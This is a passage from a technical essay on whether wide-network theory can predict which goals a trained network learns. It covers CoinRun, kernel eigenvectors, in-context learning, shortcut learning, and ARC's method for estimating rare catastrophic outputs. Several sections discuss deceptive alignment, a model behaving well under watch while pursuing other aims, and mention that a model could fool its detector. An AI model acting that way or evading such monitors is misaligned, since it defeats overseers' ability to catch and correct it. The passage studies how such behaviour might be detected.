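$$u_Q(T)-u_Q(0) = A\,\big(u_S(T)-u_S(0)\big).$$

The prediction requires no assumption about width or how far the kernel moves. In the experiment, the kernel moved as far as 4.8 times its initial size from where it started, and ended 2.4 times its initial size away. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones. Their relative error was 16.5%, perhaps because real training takes discrete steps.

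The set $Q$ can be anything, so it could consist of levels where the coin has moved. But calculating $A$ requires the slopes on those levels throughout the training run, and once training is over we could just run the trained agent on them. The equation can therefore explain a result only after the fact. The paper's predictive results are about average error on new examples from the same source.

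Those results have a practical use. Litman and Guo derive a rule that updates a weight only if its average gradient across a batch is large compared with its variation. They used it to fine-tune a small language model on preferences between pairs of answers, with 30% of the preferences deliberately reversed, and accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.641. A rule like this may help when the training signal is noisy, but it does not help to choose between goals that fit a clean signal equally well.

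### The discretization hypothesis

The main opposing view, the discretization hypothesis, is that real networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues compare making a network wider and deeper to using a finer grid in a numerical calculation. If the hypothesis is right, finite size typically makes performance worse, and its only benefits are savings in data, time, memory and computation.

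Simon and colleagues say they would be proved wrong by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be achieved in any other way. Pleiss and Cunningham's results do not show such a benefit, since a different scaling rule also restores feature learning. The same point weakens the original argument of Roberts and Yaida, who wrote that infinitely wide networks cannot learn representations.

However, the hypothesis is about performance, and a claim about goals needs a stronger hypothesis. Finite size could change which of two equally good solutions training finds without affecting the loss. The hypothesis would still hold, because the change would not be a benefit, but the limit would be a bad guide to goals. There may also be no single ideal network to approximate. In very deep residual networks, each layer's contribution has to shrink as the depth $L$ grows. Shrinking it in proportion to $1/L$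 or to $1/\sqrt L$ gives two different limits, and Simon and colleagues report that transformers scaled in these two ways converge to qualitatively different solutions.

Defenders of the limits can reply that the corrections are probably small in practice. Roberts and Yaida themselves think most practical networks have a small ratio of depth to width. If infinite-width theory predicted a clear preference for the coin, a correction of a few per cent would not reverse it. Finite size would change the outcome only if the two goals were nearly tied.

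This is a reasonable reply, but a small $L/n$ is not enough to establish it. Litman and Guo saw a kernel change by several times its own size, which is hard to treat as a small correction to a fixed kernel, although it is compatible with a feature-learning limit. The amount of data also matters. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* argues that the ratio of training examples to width may be more fundamental than the distinction between lazy and feature-learning scaling. For 50,000 images and a width of 10,000, that ratio is 5. For a language model of the same width trained on a trillion words, it is 100 million, if we count each word as an example. In a limit that fixes the data while the width grows, the ratio goes to zero.

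## The view that goals lie outside these theories

The views described so far differ on which mathematical description of a wide network is accurate enough. According to the fourth view, the main problem would remain even if we found the right limit for a production model and solved its equations. The solution would consist of kernels, distributions of neurons and average losses, and neither "wants the coin" nor "is deceptive" is among these quantities. We would still have to work out which kernels or distributions belong to a system that wants the coin, and the theory provides no method for doing so.

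Some of the theorists largely agree. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their theory farthest from psychology, with interpretability in between. They expect all three levels to be necessary, and think a mathematical theory of training will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning on its own.

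People who hold this view argue that functions that mean something to people are hard to write down. For example, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats given only the pixels of a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory that had to define "dog" or "coin" in its equations would face the same difficulty.

### From outputs to goals

The argument needs some care, because in one sense the limits do determine goals. The lazy limit gives the network's average output on any input, and an objective in the behavioural sense is just a good summary of those outputs. What is missing is the translation. A property such as "seeks the coin" corresponds to a set $G$ of functions. If $P(f)$ is the prior probability of the function $f$, the probability that training produces a system with that property is

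$$P(G\mid S) = \frac{\sum_{f\in G\cap S} P(f)}{\sum_{f\in S} P(f)},$$

where $S$ is the set of functions that fit the training data. The theory provides $P(f)$, but we have to provide $G$.

For the coin, $G$ is easy to define. We could list a thousand levels with the coin moved and let $G$ contain every function that collects it in at least 900 of them. For deception, we would have to decide which patterns of behaviour count. A deceptive system behaves well when it expects to be caught and badly otherwise, so which patterns count depends on what the system could infer about its overseers from each input, and nobody has a formula for that.

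Eigenfunctions, the patterns that a kernel only rescales, don't help much. In the example in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, where the inputs are evenly spaced numbers, they are mostly sine waves. A co-author explains in the discussion that eigenfunctions depend on the inputs and the kernel but not on the correct outputs. We can write any function as a sum of these waves, but "deceptive" would then correspond to an enormous, irregular set of coefficient lists.

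Some questions about meaning are much easier. The same post suggests using the kernel to check whether a network will treat a photograph of a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass. This is a choice between object and background, like the choice between coin and wall, and posing it takes only three photographs. The argument from level of description is therefore weak for goals we can specify with examples, and strong for goals we can define only through what a system believes or intends.

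The case for this view is even stronger for goals in the internal sense. Two networks can compute the same function, one by searching through plans and the other by looking up stored answers, and a prior over functions cannot distinguish between them. The feature-learning limits describe the hidden units, but they use a very minimal notion of a feature. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still debate what feature learning is, and agree only that the hidden activity on a given input must change from its initial value. They list a formal definition of the features that networks learn as an open problem. Yang and Hu prove that a µP network learns features in this sense, but that does not guarantee that any unit will come to respond to coins.

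Another difficulty is that these theories mostly aim to predict averages. Suppose a model has a typical loss of 2 but does something terrible on one input in a million, with a loss of 100. The rare failure raises the average loss by only about 0.0001. Predicting the average loss to within a hundredth of a per cent, or 0.0002, would be a major achievement, but a theory that did so would still miss the failure.

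### A theory of data

Another version of the view is that we need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues list this among the objections to their programme and partly accept it. No learning method can generalize well on arbitrary data, so deep learning must exploit some structure that images, sounds and texts share. They also report evidence that quite different designs learn similar things. Two image generators, a transformer and a convolutional network, produced nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. If the design matters this little, the data probably largely explains what the networks learn.

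The limit theorems take the data as given. In the lazy limit, the training examples enter the formula as inputs $X$ and targets $y$, and the formula applies equally to photographs and random numbers. Solvable models of nonlinear feature learning often assume inputs with independent random components. But whether a language model learns to be honest or merely to sound honest presumably depends on how often the two differ in its training text. No existing theory of wide networks describes text in a way that could represent this difference.

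Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. CoinRun suggests that they are right. The coin's position in the training levels is a fact about the data, and we could use a theory of data to see that two goals fit those levels equally well. But we would still need a theory of learning to predict which goal training produces.

### Recognizable features in the empirical kernel

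One reply to the argument from level of description is that a quantity from the theory may turn out to have a human meaning. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looked for features in the empirical NTK, a table of similarities between inputs computed from the gradients of an actual trained network. Each eigenvector of this table assigns a number to each input. A property such as "the next word is a verb" does the same, so an eigenvector could represent a feature of this kind. Lin conjectures that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that the network has learned.

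The first test used a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Researchers already knew how such a network solves the problem. It converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into waves of the form $\cos(2\pi k a/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi k b/29)$, then combines them into waves in $a+b$. Lin trained a network with 512 hidden units on 70% of the 841 possible input pairs. The network first memorized the training examples and later suddenly began to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking.

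The eigenvalues of the trained network's kernel fell into two distinct blocks of 56, the number of directions needed for two families of waves. A block that completely contains a family would score 28, while random directions score about 1.8. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in $a$, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in $a+b$. Lin obtained similar results with other random seeds and other divisors.

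The first block was present before training. Part of the kernel is zero unless two sums share a number in the same position, and this part stays roughly the same if we shift all the numbers by one. This kind of symmetry produces waves, as a commenter on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* had suggested about the sine waves there. The second block barely matched the waves in $a+b$ at the start. The match improved during training, fastest around when grokking began. The lazy theory, in which the kernel never changes, would have predicted the waves in the inputs but not the waves in $a+b$ that the network needs for the answer.

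In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found a similar sequence in a different task. While the network was overfitting, the leading eigenfunctions were spurious features that did not generalize. The eigenfunctions matched the predictive parts of the input only later.

Lin repeated the analysis on a small transformer that had learned the same kind of sum. Transformers use only a few wave frequencies, which vary with the random seed, and this one used two. In several layers, groups of four or five leading eigenvectors scored 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 for the waves at those two frequencies, while random directions scored at most 0.16.

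The most realistic test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google with about 270 million weights. Lin collected 1,024 short passages from a set of simple children's stories, 128 for each of eight parts of speech. Each passage was chosen so that both the actual next word and the word the model predicted belonged to that part of speech. The full table of gradients was far too large to store, so Lin used a method that finds the leading eigenvectors without writing the table down. This gave 25 directions for each of the model's 18 layers.

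Lin then tested how well the best direction identified each of 14 grammatical features in passages that weren't used to choose it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. As a baseline, Lin applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, to the model's hidden activity.

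| Feature of the predicted word | Empirical NTK | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Average of all 14 features | 0.888 | 0.854 |

The empirical NTK did better on every feature except the third person, although the average advantage was only about 0.03.

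These results weaken the claim that kernels have nothing to do with meaning, but they do much less to show that infinite-width theory can predict meaning. None of the three models was in the lazy regime, and Lin describes the work as extrapolating the kernel far beyond the conditions under which anyone has proved anything about it. The method also analyses a model that already exists. Lin notes that the results are correlations, and that nobody has shown that intervening on one of these directions changes the model's behaviour.

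Another reason for caution is that every grammatical feature was a property of the word the model was about to predict. The kernel is computed from gradients of the output, so it is not very surprising that it groups passages with similar outputs. Interstice suspected that the lazy limit has internal directions that merely track the output, and this experiment can't rule out something similar in Gemma. The modular arithmetic results are better evidence because the waves in $a$ and $b$ are intermediate steps, not answers.

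Finding a goal would be harder than finding a part of speech, which Lin could label automatically with a grammar program. To identify the direction for "seeks the coin", we would need inputs on which seeking the coin and running right require different actions, and we could then simply watch what the agent does on those inputs. Lin's suggestion of using the kernel to monitor when a network acquires a feature during training seems more promising, since it could reveal a change before it shows up in behaviour. In the modular arithmetic experiments, though, the kernel and the behaviour changed at about the same time.

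### Memorized tasks and general algorithms

A second reply is that theory can sometimes predict which algorithm a network will learn, and that an algorithm is closer to a goal than a kernel is. The best example comes from in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

Suppose that each input, or prompt, contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new $x$, and that the network has to predict the missing $y$. In every prompt $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus some noise of size $\sigma$. The hidden list of numbers $w$ is the task, and it varies from prompt to prompt. During training it is always one of $T$ fixed tasks $w_1,\dots,w_T$. One way to do well is to memorize these tasks and work out which of them the prompt is using:

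$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} p_k\,w_k,\qquad p_k \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w_k\cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

Another is to ignore the list and fit the examples directly, using a standard statistical method called ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}+\sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With enough examples in the prompt, both rules predict well on the training tasks. On a new task, the first rule predicts as if the prompt came from whichever memorized task fits best, while the second adapts to the new task.

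Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts of this kind. With few tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing rule. Above a certain number, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve new tasks. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified form of attention, the component that lets a transformer compare different parts of its input. In their limit, the number of components in $x$, the length of the prompt and the number of tasks all grow in proportion.

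Geometry gives some intuition for why the number of training tasks matters. Suppose $x$ has 100 components and there are 50 training tasks. The training tasks all lie in a 50-dimensional space, so training provides no information about the other 50 dimensions. On average, half of a new random task's squared length lies in those other dimensions, and a network that has learned to search only combinations of the training tasks will miss that half. With 100 or more training tasks in general position, the tasks span all 100 dimensions.

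This is much like predicting a learned goal in the behavioural sense. Two rules do well on the training tasks but behave differently on other tasks, and the theory uses a measurable property of the data to predict which one the network will follow. It also partly answers the demand for a theory of data, because that property, the diversity of tasks, belongs to the training set. Training loss alone would not have given the right prediction. The memorizing rule has the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, but the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues did not follow it when there were enough tasks.

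However, both rules are methods for predicting $y$ accurately. A network that memorizes fails on a new task mainly because it lacks the ability to solve it, so it is more like the agent that got stuck when its screen was upside down than the one that skilfully ran past the coin. The result also doesn't establish that the network has a goal in the internal sense, because a network can compute the ridge regression answer from a formula without representing the error that this answer minimizes or searching for ways to reduce it. We can reasonably call the result a prediction about a learned algorithm, but calling it a prediction about a learned objective stretches the term. A closer analogue would be a solvable model in which the network is equally capable of two tasks and the data determine which one it carries out.

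The theory also started from two algorithms that researchers had already written down, but with a language model, we wouldn't know which two algorithms to compare.

### Estimating bad outputs without naming a goal

The third reply accepts that nobody can define deception in terms of weights, and tries to make the definition unnecessary. The plan comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The centre is a nonprofit group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Let $M$ be a model, let $C$ be a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and let $\mathcal D$ be a distribution of inputs. The quantity of interest is

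$$p = \mathbb E_{x\sim \mathcal D}\big[C(M(x))\big],$$

the probability of a catastrophic output. Developers would train the model to make $p$ small while searching for distributions that make it large. The formula doesn't mention what the model wants.

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to run the model on $N$ random inputs and count the catastrophes. When $p$ is small, the typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. Knowing the model's structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose we knew that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$, whereas sampling catastrophes directly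 would take about $10^{18}$ runs.

The centre does not expect people to understand this structure. The explanation of a network might be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to compute an estimate. The centre calls such an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and does not assume that the cases checked are representative. For example, suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, but an algorithm tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. With no further information, a mechanistic algorithm should estimate an average of $100/2^n$ rather than extrapolate from the sample to 1, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

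Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carry out the first step of this plan in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They use the weights of one particular multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, to estimate its average output over random inputs, whereas theories of wide networks usually fix the input and average over random weights.

Their method, cumulant propagation, pushes a description of the whole distribution of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Its second-order version keeps track of the average $\mu_i$ of each unit and the covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$, which measure how strongly two units vary together. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ changes them exactly as follows:

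$$\mu \to W\mu,\qquad \Sigma \to W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top}.$$

The next step applies the fixed curve $\varphi$ to each unit. Here the method pretends that the inputs to the units follow a Gaussian distribution with the averages and covariances just calculated. If $Y_i$ is a Gaussian variable with average $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}$, the new values are

$$\mu_i \to \mathbb E[\varphi(Y_i)],\qquad \Sigma_{ii}\to \operatorname{Var}[\varphi(Y_i)],\qquad \Sigma_{ij}\to \Sigma_{ij}\,\mathbb E[\varphi'(Y_i)]\,\mathbb E[\varphi'(Y_j)].$$

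If the inputs to two ReLU units have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, each unit's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Each unit has a slope of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the covariance of the outputs is approximately $0.1\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 = 0.025$, close to the exact value of about 0.0258. The algorithm repeats these two steps until it reaches the output, without running the network on any input.

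Activity in real networks is not quite Gaussian. The first two orders of cumulants are the averages and covariances, and the third describes lopsidedness. Every order from the third up is zero for a Gaussian, so these cumulants measure the deviations. Tracking cumulants up to order $k$ gives a mean squared error that shrinks like $1/n^k$ as the width $n$ grows. The best version of the algorithm reaches a given small error in about $1/n$ of the time sampling needs. Wu and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and random weights.

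In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the improvement depended heavily on depth. With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was between about 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm started to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the natural variation of the output, is at most

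$$c_k\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^k,$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $c_k$ is a constant for each order. The measured errors roughly followed this pattern at large depths. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the fourth-order error by about 16, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth at all.

The ratio of depth to width also governs finite-width corrections. It is 0.01 for the earlier example of 100 layers of width 10,000, lower than the 0.016 of the four-layer networks in this experiment. If the conjecture holds, depth alone would not rule out good estimates at that size, although tracking high-order cumulants across 10,000 units would take a great deal of computation. The Alignment Research Center still treats random networks as an unfinished problem, and in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* it offers a prize pool of at least \$100,000 for better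 algorithms.

For safety, results on rare events matter more than results on averages. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a unit's input exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, their algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many sampled runs would usually include no such event.

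### Random and trained networks

All of these guarantees apply to untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why training causes trouble. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but in a trained network particular high-order deviations can become much more important. A coin detector is presumably an example, since training creates it by arranging many weights in an unusual way.

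The centre's proposed solution is to build up the explanation alongside the network. After every training step, a second procedure would update "advice" about which deviations to track. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this need not take longer than training itself, so the total time would at most roughly double. The centre considers that worth it to avoid catastrophe. It regards the result for random networks as the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

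The evidence from networks that have changed during training is modest. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network stopped being random as it learned. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work by current and former members of the centre, reports that methods using a model's internals did better than naive sampling but worse than methods that only ran the model on more cleverly chosen inputs.

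If the method did extend to trained systems, the centre hopes that it would detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim, even if the model looked harmless on every training input. The method could then also change what models learn. Ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster and so never teach the model to avoid it, whereas training on a mechanistic estimate could take the disaster into account without sampling it.

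Even without the word "goal", people still have to use judgment in choosing the detector $C$ and the distribution $\mathcal D$. "This output is catastrophic" is easier to define than "this system is deceptive", but the centre acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector might fool it. The distribution matters just as much. On the original CoinRun levels, the probability that the agent runs past the coin is exactly zero, so even a perfect estimate on those levels would not reveal the problem. A person or an automated search would have to propose levels where the coin is elsewhere.

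## Which cue a network follows when several fit the training data

The coin and the right-hand wall are two cues that agreed on every training level. A much smaller problem has the same structure, and we can solve it exactly for both lazy training and feature learning.

Suppose each input contains three cues, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In training, all three always match the correct output. They differ only in strength: the network receives the first cue multiplied by 1.2 and the other two unchanged. A linear rule with weights $\beta_1,\beta_2,\beta_3$ fits every training example if

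$$1.2\,\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3=1.$$

Infinitely many rules satisfy this equation. Lazy training is a form of kernel regression, and here it finds the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights. The three cues then contribute 0.419, 0.291 and 0.291 to the output, for a total of 1. On a test input where the first cue is $+1$ and the other two are $-1$, the output is $0.419-0.291-0.291$, or about $-0.16$, so the network follows the two weaker cues.

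Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a diagonal linear network, a simple network that can also learn features. Each of its weights is a difference of two squares, $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and training adjusts $u_i$ and $v_i$, which all start at $\alpha$. For squared loss and very small steps, they prove that as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the network finds the rule that fits the data with the smallest sum of absolute weights, provided that training reaches zero error. Fitting the data with the first cue alone takes a weight of $1/1.2$, or 0.83, while either of the others would need a weight of 1. The first cue therefore gets all the weight, and the output on the test input is $+1$, the opposite of the earlier network's answer, although both networks fit the training data perfectly.

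The difference comes from how the weights grow. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$ itself, so $u_i$ grows exponentially, and it grows faster for a stronger cue. From a tiny starting value it has to grow by a large factor, and a growth rate that is 20% higher compounds into a large lead. From a large starting value it hardly needs to change, so the lead never builds up. For any starting size, the solution is

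$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2\sinh(s_i\,\nu),$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of cue $i$ and $\nu$ is whatever number makes the rule fit the data. In the three-cue problem this gives the following results.

| Starting size $\alpha$ | Contribution of the first cue | Output when the first cue conflicts with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | +0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | +0.70 |
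| approaching 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

The answer changes sign near $\alpha=0.14$, but it approaches $+1$ very slowly as the starting size shrinks. Woodworth and colleagues show that this two-layer model may need an exponentially small starting size to get close to the limit, although deeper versions get close at much larger starting sizes.

The two solutions are also sensitive to different things. Raising the second cue's strength from 1 to 1.21 makes it the strongest cue and changes the answer in the small-start limit from $+1$ to $-1$, while the lazy answer only moves from $-0.16$ to $-0.26$. Doubling the starting size of the first cue's parameters instead changes the lazy answer from $-0.16$ to $+0.48$ and leaves the small-start limit the same. We would therefore need to know a lazy network's initialization in detail to forecast its behaviour, whereas for a feature-learning network we would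 need to know which cue is strongest, even if the cues are close in strength.

This problem is a solvable stand-in for the two regimes, but it doesn't prove anything about width, since changing the starting size alone moves the network between them. Woodworth and colleagues also solve a wide version, in which each input has its own set of $k$ hidden units and $k$ grows without bound. The result then depends on $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the initial output. If this product grows, the network is lazy, and if it shrinks to zero, the network minimizes the sum of absolute weights. Lazy scaling starts with an output of about one, so the product grows. Mean-field scaling starts with an output of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which keeps the product constant and puts the network somewhere in the middle of the table.

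### Margins in wide networks

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. The weights keep growing, so we have to ask in which direction they grow. For a plain linear classifier, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, the direction converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of $y_i f(x_i)$ over the training examples, or roughly the classifier's confidence on its worst example. We can make any margin larger by scaling up $f$, so the comparison needs a limit on the size of $f$:

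$$\max_{\|f\|\le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i f(x_i).$$

The solution depends on how we measure the size of the weights. In the three-cue problem, limiting the sum of squared weights spreads the weight over all three cues, while limiting the sum of their absolute values puts all of it on the first.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove a corresponding result for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. If only the output layer trains, the features stay fixed and the classifier maximizes a kernel margin, with size measured as a sum of squares over all the neurons. If both layers train under mean-field scaling, it maximizes a different margin, with size measured as the total amount of weight on the neurons. The second measure lets weight concentrate on a few useful kinds of neuron, much as it concentrates on one cue in the example.

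In the paper's experiments with 1,000 hidden units, training both layers produced class boundaries made of straight segments, while training only the output layer produced smooth curves. When only two of the input's 15 components mattered, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer. This fits the paper's theory, in which the error bound for training both layers (feature learning) depends mainly on the number of relevant components, while the bound for training only the output layer (the kernel method) depends on the total number.

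The theorem specifies the function a feature-learning network ends up with, including its values on inputs unlike the training data. But it assumes that training settles on a fixed direction, that the initial neurons cover every direction, and that the units are smoother than ReLU units. The paper has only a partial result for ReLU units. The theorem also doesn't estimate the width or training time required. Chizat and Bach know of no direct way to solve the margin problem for high-dimensional inputs, so in practice a forecaster would have to train the network to find the function it learns.

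### Predictive cues and available cues

In 2020, Pezeshki and colleagues described a related effect called gradient starvation. With the logistic loss, an example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$. Once a strong cue has raised the margin to 5, this factor is only 0.7%, so the example contributes little to learning any other cue.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, point out that the "strength" of a cue in this account combines predictivity, which is how often the cue matches the correct label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input. To vary the two separately, they built datasets in which each input was a list of 100 numbers that encoded two cues. The "core" cue predicted the label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" cue was never more predictive than the core cue,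 but it could be many times larger in the input. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough compared with the core cue, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% and 64 times the size of the core cue produced a clear bias, which grew with the network's depth. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

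The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. In photographs of birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on photographs where bird and background conflicted. Because these interventions change availability directly, they are good evidence that it affects which cue a network uses.

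Their theoretical explanation uses the lazy limit. They measure how much the predicted function changes when one cue becomes slightly more available. Let $a_i$ be the availability of cue $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that increases with its predictivity. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the difference in sensitivity between the two cues is proportional to

$$(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\big).$$

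The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu=1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu=1.04$, so the network should be more sensitive to the less predictive cue if that cue is at least about 24% more available.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, but their proof doesn't support so strong a claim. The calculation assumes that the examples in each class are almost identical, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and leaves out the part of the tangent kernel that comes from training the input weights. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative. Their companion theorem, that linear networks are unbiased, also shows less than it seems to. Under the same assumptions, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction, so changing a cue's availability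 can only rescale the prediction, and their measure of bias is zero by construction. Yet that eigenfunction gives cue $i$ a weight of $a_i^2\mu_i$, which favours the more available cue, just as lazy training did in the three-cue problem. In the experiments, the cues often disagreed, so the data determined the best linear weights. When the cues never disagree, several weightings fit the data equally well, and something else must determine which one even a linear network learns.

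Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also criticize the assumption of nearly identical examples. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in cluster $k$, and $v$ the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue for the direction of cluster $k$ and its weight in the trained network are then

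$$\lambda_k = v+\pi_k,\qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{v+\pi_k}.$$

If two clusters contain 90% and 10% of the examples and the variance is 0.25, the eigenvalues are 1.15 and 0.35. The network learns the common direction about three times as fast as the rare one, and ends with weights of 0.78 on the common direction and 0.29 on the rare one. If the variance were only 0.001, the final weights would be 0.999 and 0.990. The network would still learn the common cue first, but that cue would have almost no lasting advantage. The formula for the final weights describes the best linear function for squared loss, so it doesn't depend on the lazy limit.

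This result also shows that large margins are not the only cause of shortcuts. Some remedies penalize large outputs to stop the margin from growing. Lim and colleagues prove that when this penalty is very strong, a linear network trained on the logistic loss relies on the cues in the same proportions as one trained on squared loss, so it still favours the shortcut.

Lim and colleagues then looked at a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces. The labels the network followed matched the leading eigenvectors of its empirical kernel better than the true labels did. But they identified those labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on the test set, so the experiment connects a known shortcut with the kernel and doesn't predict an unknown one. In some cases, their measure also missed a shortcut because a stronger one was present.

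### A shortcut that suppresses the intended rule

Feature learning can fail to favour the intended rule, even though it lets a network build new features rather than rely on the cues that are easy at initialization. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a problem in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct label is $-x_1x_2$. The network has to learn whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

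The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with mean-field scaling, and both layers train on fresh batches of data. Without the shortcut, such a network can learn XOR from roughly $d$ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. With it, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, the same amount of training leads to

$$\text{accuracy where the cues agree} \to 1,\qquad \text{accuracy where they conflict} \to 0$$

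as $d$ grows. This is an off-distribution guarantee of the kind that bears on goals, because conflicts between the cues become vanishingly rare in training and the theorem states what the network does on them. It holds for finite networks whose width can grow far more slowly than $d$.

At first both cues grow at similar exponential rates, but the shortcut starts with an advantage. Its gradient depends on one number, while XOR's depends on a combination of two, so the extra push that XOR receives at each step is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 100 if $d$ is 10,000. The shortcut soon produces large margins on most examples, and the gradient for XOR then becomes exponentially small, which is a proven case of gradient starvation.

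If conflicts are more common, the network can recover. In simulations with $d=100$ and larger values of $\lambda$, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The network ended up with separate groups of neurons for XOR and for the shortcut, and it never fully forgot the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't have a full theory of this case and suggest the mean-field limit as a way to get one. For a simplified model with one neuron, they calculate when XOR overtakes the shortcut:

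$$\tau = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, and $w_0$ is the initial size of the XOR feature. With $w_0=0.01$, the crossing comes at a $\tau$ of about 13 if 10% of examples contain a conflict, 59 if 1% do, and 404 if 0.1% do. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the crossing time grows without bound.

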